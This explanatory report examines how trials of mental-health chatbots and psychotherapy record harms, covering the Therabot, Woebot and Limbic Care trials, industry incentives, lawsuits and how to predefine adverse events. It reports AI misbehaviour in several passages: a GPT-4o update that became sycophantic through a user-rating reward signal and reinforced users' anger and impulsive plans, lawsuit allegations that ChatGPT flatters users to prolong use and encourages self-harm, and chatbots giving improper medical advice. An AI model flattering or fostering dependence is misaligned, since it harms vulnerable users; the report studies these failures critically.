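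| | Therabot | Woebot | Limbic Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Dartmouth researchers who developed it | Employees of Woebot Health | The app's developers, from the company Limbic and several universities |
| Participants | 210 | 160 | 540 |
| Length | Four weeks, then four more of optional use | Two weeks | Six weeks |
| Control group | Waiting list | Scripted Woebot | Digital CBT workbook |
| Main exclusions for safety | Suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania, psychosis | Suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year | Self-reported risk of harming oneself or others, high alcohol intake, frequent drug use, recent change of psychiatric medication |
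| How the team looked for harm | Clinicians supervised the replies | Conversations, study assessments and a review of every generated reply | A weekly question to every participant |

All three teams tested their own product, and all three turned away people at known risk of suicide. This is an understandable precaution in a trial, and *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that excluding high-risk groups was the main way studies of digital treatments limited risk. But people in severe distress turn to chatbots, so the trials provide the least evidence about the users most likely to come to serious harm.

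Dartmouth College funded the Therabot trial, which recruited adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate chatbot replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention only the 13 corrections. The total of 28 interventions combines concerns about the user's state with failures in the chatbot's output.

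Whether the 15 count as adverse events depends on the definition. Many people with depression have suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot that gets them to say so may have helped them. But the trial screened people for suicidal thoughts before admitting them, so some of these thoughts may have been new. Comparing the two groups would help, but that is difficult because people on the waiting list had no conversations with Therabot for staff to read, so this method would have missed their suicidal thoughts even if they were just as common.

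Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot with clinicians watching, and a user who received bad medical advice also received a correction. The trial's safety results therefore apply to Therabot under supervision, and the same software could do more harm without those clinicians.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 pilot study of a CBT chatbot for students, cites the Therabot trial as having found no adverse events, but does not mention that Therabot's staff had stepped in. It uses the citation to support its own result, which was that no serious adverse events occurred and no participant reported feeling worse because of the chatbot.

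Woebot Health paid for this trial and employed Campellone and the other 14 authors at the time. After the trial ended, two members of the study team read each of the generative version's 2,207 replies. All the replies passed this review, which required that they give no medical advice or diagnosis, use no offensive language and not answer off-topic questions.

The reviewers also noted four replies that passed but were undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they felt hungover. Woebot replied that this often comes from drinking too much, and added "that can mean having a good time and creating memories." A clinician might well object to that reply, particularly if the user had a drinking problem, but it broke none of the rules. The 100% pass rate therefore depends heavily on which rules the team chose. The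 review was unusually complete, since the team read everything instead of a sample.

The paper also reports no serious adverse events and none related to the device. It does not give the total number of adverse events, so there may have been others that were not serious and were judged unrelated to Woebot. Suppose Maria, the invented patient, had joined this trial and become more hopeless in the second week. If the staff had blamed her marriage, her case would be consistent with the published statement. A reader would need the number of adverse events of every kind in each group to see whether such cases were more common with the generative version.

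A program also scanned messages for signs that users might harm themselves or others. It flagged at least one message from about 25% of people using the generative version and 17% of those using the scripted one. Campellone and colleagues call the two groups consistent. With about 80 people in each, chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but the trial was also too small to rule out a real difference. It lasted only two weeks, with no follow-up, so it could not have detected anything that develops slowly.

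The Limbic Care trial comes closest to active collection. Each week, McFadyen and colleagues asked every participant whether they had had any new adverse physical or mental health events, and invited those who said yes to describe them. Participants completed about 85% of the weekly surveys. Over six weeks, 37.0% of the app group and 38.3% of the workbook group reported at least one event, ranging from infections to family conflicts. After the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, the odds ratio had an uncertainty interval of 0.80 to 1.30, so the true rate could be somewhat higher in either group.

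When asked a simple question, more than a third of participants had something to report, but the similar rate in the workbook group suggests that most of what they reported was unrelated to the app.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked for events that participants blamed on the app. Of the 190 events in the app group, one description mentioned the app negatively, saying that it had not relieved the person's stress at work. The paper reports this as 0.05%, but one in 190 is 0.5%. This counts only complaints, and a user whose anxiety rose because the exercises made her dwell on her worries might never realize that the app was the cause. The comparison with the workbook group is therefore better evidence.

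No event met the international standard for a serious adverse event. At the rate Klatte's team estimated for psychotherapy trials, about 25 of the 531 people in the analysis would have had one. Limbic's participants were not patients in treatment and the trial was short, so a much lower figure is plausible. But the researchers relied on participants to report events in a survey, and may have missed people who were in hospital and didn't fill it in that week.

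Participants completed anxiety and depression questionnaires every week, so the data would show who deteriorated and when, but the results section gives only average changes. Anxiety in the app group fell by 2.46 points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals varied) of 3.94. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of app users ended with a higher anxiety score than they began with, many of them by only a point or two. The figure would be slightly lower for the workbook group. In some exploratory analyses, the researchers removed nine people with extreme score changes, which they considered likely to be measurement errors. This could have excluded someone who had become much worse.

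Participants in the Limbic trial also barely used either product. The app group spent an average of 61 minutes on the app over six weeks, and the workbook group spent 16 minutes on the workbook. Therabot's users averaged about six hours in four weeks. The Limbic trial is good evidence that, for people like its participants, an hour with this app is about as safe as 16 minutes with a workbook. It provides very little evidence about the safety of talking to a chatbot for hours every night.

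These trials also used older models. Woebot's trial, in October 2023, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Therabot used Falcon and Llama 2, two open models of about the same age. Newer models make different mistakes, so the counts of output failures in these trials should not be applied to current products.

### General-purpose chatbots and companions

Trials of therapy chatbots mostly measure symptoms, but a depression questionnaire would not detect some of the harms people fear from companion products. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured several of these harms in a 2025 trial. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the researchers asked about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

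The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation, such as personal or impersonal ones. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is worse than not using one. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial is most useful here for its list of outcomes, which other researchers could measure in a properly controlled trial of a companion product.

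In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only completed assessments. They set out to measure depression, anxiety and well-being. With this design, researchers can also compare deterioration across all three groups. That is more informative than testing a therapy chatbot only against a waiting list, because many users would otherwise turn to ChatGPT.

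An earlier trial compared XiaoE, a CBT chatbot, with an e-book and a general chatbot in 148 students. Im and Woo record that XiaoE did better on depression but that the researchers did not report on safety. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed the trial separately, also found no results on adverse events and no description of how the researchers assessed them.

### Under-recording or selective reporting

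Trials of apps and chatbots show the same pattern as psychotherapy trials, and under-recording is the better-supported explanation. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* included only studies that addressed safety in some way, yet 35% of them had collected no safety data and another 9% relied on passive collection. Gómez Bergin and colleagues searched the protocols, results papers and supplementary documents of 23 completed trials of digital treatments and found no mention of adverse events for seven of the trials.

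There are also signs of selective reporting. The protocol for one trial in Gómez Bergin's review included a symptom checklist for adverse events, but the results paper did not report adverse events. At least four of the youth studies that Munir and colleagues reviewed describe how the researchers assessed adverse events but give no findings. Perhaps no adverse events occurred in those studies and the researchers saw no need to say so. That explanation is less convincing for some other trials in Gómez Bergin's review, which reported no adverse events even though participants had dropped out for reasons that would count as adverse events, some of them serious.

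Researchers published many of the harms in these trials without calling them adverse events. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* lists seven studies that reported no adverse events. In one of them, some participants' symptoms had got worse. In another, a large trial, an online insomnia treatment had led to a sustained increase in mania. Five more studies described problems such as deterioration or a change in medication but did not count them as adverse events. A reader who searched these papers for "adverse events" would have missed the harms.

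Outside researchers have had limited success getting the underlying records. For *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis*, a team asked 169 authors for data on individual adverse events, and 34 shared their datasets. Sixteen of the datasets contained no adverse events, and the other 18 contained 593 in total. The team could not tell what the other 135 authors had recorded.

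For generative chatbots, the evidence of selective reporting is even weaker, because few trials exist and most did not monitor adverse events. But unlike most psychotherapy trials, chatbot trials have transcripts that let someone count output failures later if nobody counted them at the time, as the Woebot team did after its trial. Outsiders would need access to the transcripts, but Woebot Health treats its trial data as confidential and decides who may see it.

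## Who gains when harms go unrecorded

In most of the trials described so far, the people who could have looked for harm also had an interest in the treatment appearing safe. A psychologist who has spent twenty years developing a therapy has reasons not to ask about harm, and so does a company that sells subscriptions to a chatbot. The table compares what six such parties could gain. These are possible motives, and the table does not show that anyone has acted on them.

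| Party | Who pays them | What they gain by not looking | Duty to record harm | Data they hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy researchers | Public funders, universities, charities | Less work, and a method that looks safer | Conditions set by funders and ethics committees; no regulator has to approve the therapy | Questionnaire scores, therapists' notes |
| Drug sponsors | Health services, insurers and patients who buy the drug | A shorter list of side effects | Strict, both in trials and after the drug is on sale | Nearly all the data from their trials |
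| Makers of regulated digital treatments | Health services, insurers, patients | A cleaner record to show regulators and buyers | Medical-device rules, which focus on serious incidents | Symptom scores, records of use, sometimes conversations |
| Makers of wellness apps | Subscribers, employers | Nothing on file that contradicts their advertising | Little, if they do not promise to treat an illness | Records of use, mood ratings |
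| General-purpose AI companies | Subscribers, business customers, investors | Fewer reasons to restrict a popular product, and fewer damaging documents | No general duty to track users' mental health; some newer laws cover particular dangers | Conversations, users' ratings of replies, records of use |
| Companion companies | Subscribers, investors | Freedom to encourage the attachment that keeps users paying | As for general-purpose AI companies, with some laws aimed at companions | Months or years of conversation with the same user |

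All six have something to lose by looking for harms, but their duties and data differ widely. Drug sponsors have the strictest duty, while the companies that hold the most detailed records of people's private troubles have one of the weakest.

A company can also partly choose its own duty, since British device rules depend on the product's stated purpose.

### Why therapy researchers did not ask

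Money only partly explains why harms go unrecorded in psychotherapy. Some researchers earn fees from books and training courses about their method. Many others have no product to sell but are loyal to a method, which psychologists call researcher allegiance. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) treats this loyalty as a non-financial conflict of interest.

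Researchers who prefer a treatment tend to find that it works better, but they may prefer it because earlier trials went well. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* cites a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons between therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, in which researchers' allegiance to a therapy was more closely linked to results in the weaker studies. If allegiance simply followed from good results, there would be no obvious reason for study quality to affect the link. A likelier explanation is that researchers test their preferred therapy against a half-hearted version of its rival.

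*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and warns against treating it as a deliberate attempt to skew results. It cites evidence that researchers who acknowledge the tendency may be less affected by it. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

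This research is about benefits, so applying it to harm is an inference. But a therapist who is convinced that a method works will probably see a patient's bad month as a stage of recovery. Researchers who believe that talking cannot hurt anyone see no need to ask about harm, so they collect no reports of it, and the lack of reports seems to confirm their belief.

Nobody outside a psychotherapy trial makes the researchers ask about harms. A company can't sell a new antidepressant until a regulator has examined its safety data, but therapists can start using a new therapy from a book without such a review.

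As long as researchers can choose whether to ask about harms, the careful ones who ask may be at a disadvantage because their numbers look worse. In the Limbic Care trial, more than a third of participants in each group reported an adverse event when asked every week. A team that tested a similar product but waited for participants to complain might have reported almost no adverse events, and a careless reader would think that product safer.

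### What AI developers stand to lose

AI companies benefit when people keep using their products. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that ChatGPT tends to agree with users in order to prolong their use, according to *美佛罗里达州总检察长起诉OpenAI* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily. Longer use yields more training data, which raises the product's commercial value, and the state says it also makes users dangerously dependent.

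Heavier use does not always bring in more revenue. When a customer pays a flat monthly fee, each extra hour of conversation only adds to the company's computing costs. But a customer who has come to depend on a chatbot is also less likely to cancel. The incentive is probably strongest for companion products, because their customers are paying for a feeling of attachment.

OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the wish to please users led it to release a harmful update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes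 favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The release was complete on 25 April. By 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and the next day they began to restore the old version. Meanwhile, the model had been reinforcing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, gives ChatGPT's audience at the time as 500 million people a week.

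OpenAI published a full explanation of this failure on 2 May, called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the numbers looked good. The mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence of benefit. The boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study had also been grateful for counselling that apparently left many of them worse off. In its explanation, OpenAI did not say whether anyone was harmed. It could have investigated this by questioning a sample of the people who had used the new version.

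The episode also shows how much of safety testing a developer decides alone. OpenAI's checks covered malicious users and questions about suicide or health, but did not test whether the model agreed too readily with users. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. A drug regulator can require a missing safety test before a product is sold, whereas OpenAI relied on its own staff to notice what its checks had left out.

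Internal research carries a further risk for a company, because opposing lawyers can obtain it. The clearest example is a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The districts' lawyers say in a court filing that Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others (Reuters report in Carrier Management, 2025). The lawyers say that Meta ended the work without publishing it, and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

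If this account is right, it was a case of selective reporting. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions." The objection to the method may have some merit, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. Meta staff apparently meant something like this when they blamed the "existing media narrative". But patients in therapy trials also know whether they are getting treatment, and researchers publish those results with a warning. One Meta researcher reportedly insisted that the study did show an effect on social comparison. The lawyers chose the quotations, and the documents behind them were not public at the time, so outsiders could not judge the study.

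Former employees have since testified in a federal trial of Meta in Oakland, California. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Béjar's testimony that the company put user numbers ahead of child safety. According to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026), a former data scientist said that because of its core metrics, the figures by which it judged the product, Meta rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's reminder to take a break by default.

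A company could respond to such cases by publishing more research or by recording less. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, having seen after a leak how people could misinterpret and misrepresent it. For a company that shares this fear, the safest choice is not to run the studies at all. Harms that it would have recorded but not published then go unrecorded, and no court can order it to hand over findings that do not exist.

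### Whether profit explains the silence

Drug trials mention harm much more often than therapy trials do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if profit were the main cause of silence. Komorowski, MacKay and Pezo (2020), in *Quality of adverse event reporting in phase III randomized controlled trials*, examined 166 trials of drugs for breast and bowel cancer. Companies at least partly funded 83% of the trials, and all but one of the 166 reports gave information on adverse events.

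Company-funded trials also had better abstracts, scoring a little under one point higher on a ten-point scale. This is weak evidence about harm reporting, because adverse events were only one of the items scored. A more direct comparison comes from trials of intravenous and invasive pain treatments, where industry-sponsored trials reported more about adverse events than the others.

Drug trials without a company behind them offer a better way to separate the effect of profit from the effect of the rules. *Identification, collection, and reporting of harms among non-industry-sponsored randomized clinical trials* covers 40 such trials in critically ill patients. Of these, 39 reported adverse events separately for each group, and the median trial met 12 of 18 CONSORT recommendations on harms. Since these researchers, like most therapy researchers, had no company's product to protect, the rules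 and habits of drug research seem to matter more than who makes money.

Other explanations are possible. Hospital staff watch critically ill patients around the clock, so they notice more adverse events, and 12 of the 40 trials appeared in one leading journal, JAMA. The trials in Vaughan's audit that combined a drug with a therapy are more convincing on this point, because the same researchers discussed the drug's adverse events more often than the therapy's.

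Company trials also have much more money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of £16.9 million for a large company-funded trial and a mean of about £1.3 million for trials funded by Britain's NIHR. A bigger budget pays for staff to ask about minor symptoms such as headaches. But money cannot be the whole explanation, given how well the trials without company sponsors did.

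The law is a more plausible explanation. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* describes a 2007 US law that requires researchers to post trial results, including adverse events, on ClinicalTrials.gov. The law is aimed at drugs and medical devices, whoever funds the trial, and doesn't cover studies of talking therapy alone.

Even when the law requires harms to be recorded, readers may not learn of them. Articles on antidepressants and antipsychotics left out many of the serious adverse events that companies had recorded. *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately part 1* (2019) found a similar problem in trials of quetiapine, a drug for bipolar depression. It looked only at harms that the trial researchers had checked for in every participant, and most of those results were missing from public sources.

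Some of these gaps arise from rules that look harmless. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) examines how researchers decide which adverse events to include. If a paper lists only events that affected at least 5% of participants, nine people in a group of 200 could develop panic attacks and the paper would not mention them. Researchers who chose a different threshold after seeing the results could omit an awkward finding without stating anything false.

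Research on sponsorship also gives reasons to distrust companies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product (margin of error 1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

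Only four papers compared harm results in sponsored and other studies, and Cochrane rates this evidence as very low in quality. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report harm results that favoured the product, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 2.93. Cochrane calls the harm results "similar", but a margin this wide is also compatible with a large bias. An earlier version of the review pointed more firmly towards bias. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites it as finding that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms.

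Companies that sponsor trials have many opportunities to influence the results. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in The Lancet. Academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. The evidence for digital products is weaker. *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health* found that company-funded trials went unpublished 1.5 times as often as others, but only 38 of the 556 trials had company funding, and chance could explain the difference.

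This research suggests that profit mainly affects how sponsors present their findings, while legal duty has more influence on whether they record harm at all. Most AI developers have the profit motive but no duty like the one on drug companies. Comparing regulated digital treatments with wellness apps would be a good test of this explanation, because the makers of both want to sell a product but only the makers of regulated treatments have to answer to a device regulator.

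### Lawsuits, rivals and conversation logs

Lawsuits are now the strongest outside pressure on AI companies to disclose harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The suit makes ten claims and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia had sued a month earlier and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits.

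The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer-protection law. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and did not adequately disclose risks it knew about. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. These are one side's claims in court and do not establish how often such harm occurs.

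OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

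Neither figure disproves the allegation. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also ask it about suicide. And if 98 teenagers each spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and two others spend four hours each, the average is under 15 minutes.

A company that can be sued for concealing known risks has a reason to publish what it knows, but it can also protect itself by not looking for harms. Lawsuits lead to disclosure more reliably when something else, such as a legal duty or a court order, already forces the company to look for them.

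In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with states under which it would pay up to $18 billion and add protections for children, according to The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). If the court approves the deal, an independent auditor will assess whether the protections work. The money alone may be a weak deterrent. Spread over ten years, it comes to at most $1.8 billion a year, about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta's shares rose slightly on the day of the agreement. Florida refused to join and called the payments "peanuts". Meta presented the agreement as a new standard for the industry and a continuation of its work to support parents and teenagers.

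A company that publishes its failures may earn trust, but it also gives critics figures that its competitors do not have to disclose. About 30% of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them. OpenAI says it wants policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company." The argument for common rules is convenient for both companies, but careful therapy researchers face the same disadvantage when they report harms and others do not. Requiring everyone to collect and publish the same figures would solve this problem for companies and researchers.

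Conversation logs make it much cheaper to look for harm. A therapy researcher has to pay someone to interview each patient, while an AI company can search millions of stored conversations for signs of crisis. OpenAI has published estimates based on its own logs. Logs also give companies less reason to avoid studying harm, because a court may order a company to produce the conversations even if it never studied them. Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges that a man accused of a university shooting used ChatGPT to plan it.

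A chat log contains only what the user typed and what the chatbot replied. If Maria has stopped seeing her friends but tells an AI companion every night that she is fine, her conversations may look harmless, so someone still has to ask her about harms.

### Where the comparison with psychotherapy fails

Psychotherapy and AI products share a basic weakness, because the people who offer the help also judge whether it does harm. They can mistake gratitude for benefit and explain away distress, and for most of the history of both fields no regulator has asked them for a count of harms. The two fields' financial incentives also partly overlap, since a private therapist who charges by the hour loses income when a client leaves, as a chatbot company does when a subscriber cancels.

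A therapist with a bad habit may harm a few dozen clients over a career, whereas OpenAI sent its sycophantic update to hundreds of millions of people within two days. OpenAI could also withdraw the update in about a day. Nobody can withdraw a harmful style of therapy from every clinic that uses it, because changing it means retraining the therapists.

Responsibility for harm is also easier to assign in therapy. Where therapists need a licence, a patient can complain to a professional body, which can stop the therapist from practising. No equivalent professional body can bar a chatbot from use, and the engineer who chose its reward signal is unlikely to meet the people it affects.

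The biggest difference is in the records. AI companies already hold much of the raw material that many therapy researchers never collected.

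## Deciding before the study which events count as harm

Even with millions of logged conversations, someone has to decide which events an AI company should count as harm, preferably before anyone has seen the results. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities*, point out that trials of digital mental-health products still have no agreed framework for identifying and reporting adverse events, so each team has to write its own list. A usable list includes each event, how severe it must be to count, and who decides whether it happened.

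### How to write the list

Duggan and colleagues advise researchers to choose events that the treatment could plausibly cause in the people they are studying, given how the condition usually develops. People with borderline personality disorder, who have unstable moods and relationships, quite often go to hospital after minor self-harm, whether or not they are in treatment. Duggan and colleagues suggest counting life-threatening self-harm and relationship breakdowns for this group. In a trial for people afraid of flying, a single hospital visit for minor self-harm would be unusual enough to count.

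The way a product works also suggests how it could hurt someone. Relaxation exercises direct attention to the body, which in some people with panic disorder brings on the attacks the exercises are meant to prevent. An app that asks about mood every day could make users brood, as it did in the EMPOWER trial. A companion product that is available at any hour could take the place of sleep or time with other people.

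Each event then needs a threshold. Duggan and colleagues describe a trial of family therapy for teenagers who used drugs. The researchers counted increased drug use as an adverse event only if it put the teenager in hospital, because teenagers' use is so erratic that an increase is hard to measure. That threshold is easy to apply, but it misses a teenager who starts taking drugs twice as often but stays out of hospital. In a randomised trial the erratic changes should affect both groups about equally, so the team could also have set a lower threshold and compared the groups.

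The wording of an event affects whether harms can be compared fairly between the app and control groups. Nobody in the control group can "lose sleep because of the app", so including that event can only make the app look worse. "Slept at least an hour less than at the start" is a fairer measure because it can happen in either group.

Next, the team decides who will judge each event. In the family-therapy trial, experts in the treatment, ethicists and medical safety officers helped define and monitor the events. Participants can report how long they slept, but a clinician should judge whether a strange belief is a delusion. That clinician should not have developed the product, and ideally should not know which group the participant is in.

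Finally, the team enters the list in the trial's protocol and registry entry before the first participant enrols. This stops anyone from dropping an awkward event or raising its threshold after seeing the results. If an unforeseen kind of harm turns up partway through, the researchers should still be able to add it to the list, note the date, and start recording it in both groups.

### Categories borrowed from drug trials

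Many researchers copy a list of harms from drug research instead of deciding which events count as harm in their own study. As a result, the psychological protocols that Duggan and colleagues examined named birth defects more often than self-harm or distress. The most common entries were death (65% of the lists), hospital care (56%) and lasting disability (43%).

Birth defects belong on a drug company's list because a drug, unlike a conversation, can reach an unborn child. A useless entry does little harm, but it suggests that nobody asked what this therapy might do to these patients. Staff using such a list would record that Maria, the invented patient, broke her wrist, but not that she became demoralised.

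The guidance behind these lists, from Britain's National Research Ethics Service, includes a catch-all category for anything else the investigator considers medically significant. One researcher might use it to record self-harm while another might not, and then the two trials' figures would not be comparable. Death and hospital care are worth keeping on any list because they are serious whatever the treatment, but the list should include other events too.

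Some teams decided they needed no list of harmful events. One team justified this in its protocol by writing "There is no evidence that CBT is harmful", although few psychotherapy trials had looked for such evidence.

### Pleasant effects left out of the MDMA trials

Researchers can also leave out effects that participants enjoy. MDMA, the drug sold illegally as ecstasy, often produces euphoria. Lykos Therapeutics tested it together with psychotherapy in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and in August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve the treatment. The letter explaining the decision (FDA, 2025) became public a year later. One of the FDA's three main objections was that Lykos had not recorded pleasant effects. The others concerned how long the benefit lasted and how many participants had taken MDMA before.

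Lykos used two definitions of an adverse event. The protocol for its second large trial defined it as "any medical occurrence in a participant", whether or not anyone thought the study had caused it. The safety manual and training slides for staff limited it to undesirable or untoward occurrences, "NOT positive or favorable effects." Staff who followed their training had no reason to write down that a patient felt euphoric. Anyone checking a trial should read the training slides as well as the protocol.

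The FDA wanted these records because some people may misuse a drug that makes them euphoric, and because a euphoric patient may not be fit to go home. Without records of when the effects began and ended, the FDA could not tell clinics how long to monitor their patients.

According to Lucid News' *Lykos Responds to Opposition by FDA Advisors to MDMA-Assisted Therapy*, Lykos said in its defense that it had taken "adverse" to mean "untoward or unfavorable", and that MDMA's potential for abuse was already well described in earlier research.

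The ordinary meaning of "untoward" supports the first argument. Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025) describes the company's definition as logical and the objection as "a bit puzzling". In a briefing document for its outside advisers, the FDA (2024) said the word "untoward" was the likely reason for the omission. But according to the same document, the FDA had told the company in March 2017 to document adverse events associated with potential abuse, and had referred it to guidance that names euphoria as a key sign. Lykos's own protocol was also broad enough to include such effects.

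Psychiatric Times' *FDA Releases Complete Response Letter on Declining MDMA-Assisted Therapy for PTSD* (2025) reports that Rick Doblin, who founded the charity that began the trials, accused the FDA of "a changing of the goalposts", but his complaint was about the design of the studies. Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* quotes him as having "no idea" why the company had not gathered data on pleasant effects.

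The second argument is stronger, but it covers only MDMA's potential for abuse. The FDA agreed that there was extensive research on this, and in 2017 it had told Lykos that no new studies devoted to it were necessary. But those older studies could not show how long patients in this treatment stayed impaired.

Lykos began recording pleasant effects in early 2023, in an extension study. Of about 43 participants, eight reported feeling relaxed, three reported euphoria, and two felt that their surroundings were unreal. The FDA found these data of little use because the study had so few participants and no placebo group. Lykos had started recording these events too late to compare them between groups.

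The omission also made the FDA trust Lykos less. FDA inspectors found several other unreported adverse events at two or more trial sites, according to Psychedelic Alpha. People who claimed to know about these events called them trivial. A former chief medical officer of Lykos thought the missing category had probably led the inspectors to investigate more thoroughly. In its letter, the FDA recommended that an independent auditor review all the study records, including recordings of the treatment sessions.

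A team can easily avoid the dispute over the word "adverse" by adding a second heading to its list for effects that staff must record whether or not anyone minds them. Staff would then have to record euphoria without having to call it an adverse event.

### Attachment and long sessions in companion products

A companion company could easily repeat Lykos's mistake of not recording pleasant effects. If a user talks to her companion for four hours a night and says she loves it, she may appear in the company's figures as a loyal, satisfied customer. Lykos assumed that pleasant effects were probably part of how the treatment worked, and a companion company might say the same of attachment. Both could be right, but nobody can find out what these effects lead to unless someone records them.

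The threshold for heavy use has to apply to each person, because averages would hide the users who matter most here. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, though a small group spent more than 40 minutes a day on them.

Not all attachment should count as harm, either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can find a bond with a chatbot pleasant and helpful. Many researchers measure dependence on chatbots with questionnaires adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked these against a clinician's assessment. Some of the questionnaires also don't separate emotional dependence from reliance on a chatbot for practical tasks. One survey of 1,000 users put 76% of them in the range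 of light to moderate dependence, which is too large a share to help much in finding the users in trouble.

Dependence may also result from poor mental health. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. It is therefore sensible to record attachment and heavy use without classifying them as harms, and to record separately what the user may be losing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can arise even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

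A company can also cause harm by withdrawing a companion product. When the AI companion Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. A trial that switches off the product when it ends could cause participants a similar loss, so the list of harms should cover the weeks after the study.

### Harm to users and output failures

Output failures need a separate list because they occur in the chatbot's replies, whereas all the events described so far happen to people. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles and found 22 types of harm and risk in the 32 that discussed the subject in general terms. They sorted these types into five groups, which a researcher can use to decide what belongs on each list.

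| Group | Examples | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and psychological | Worsening of severe illness, emotional dependence, damage to the relationship with a therapist | Harm to users |
| Behavioural and relational | Dependence that leads to isolation, poorer social development in children | Harm to users |
| Cognitive and educational | Loss of thinking skills through overreliance | Harm to users |
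| Safety failures in replies | False information, bias, sycophancy, harmful content | Output failures |
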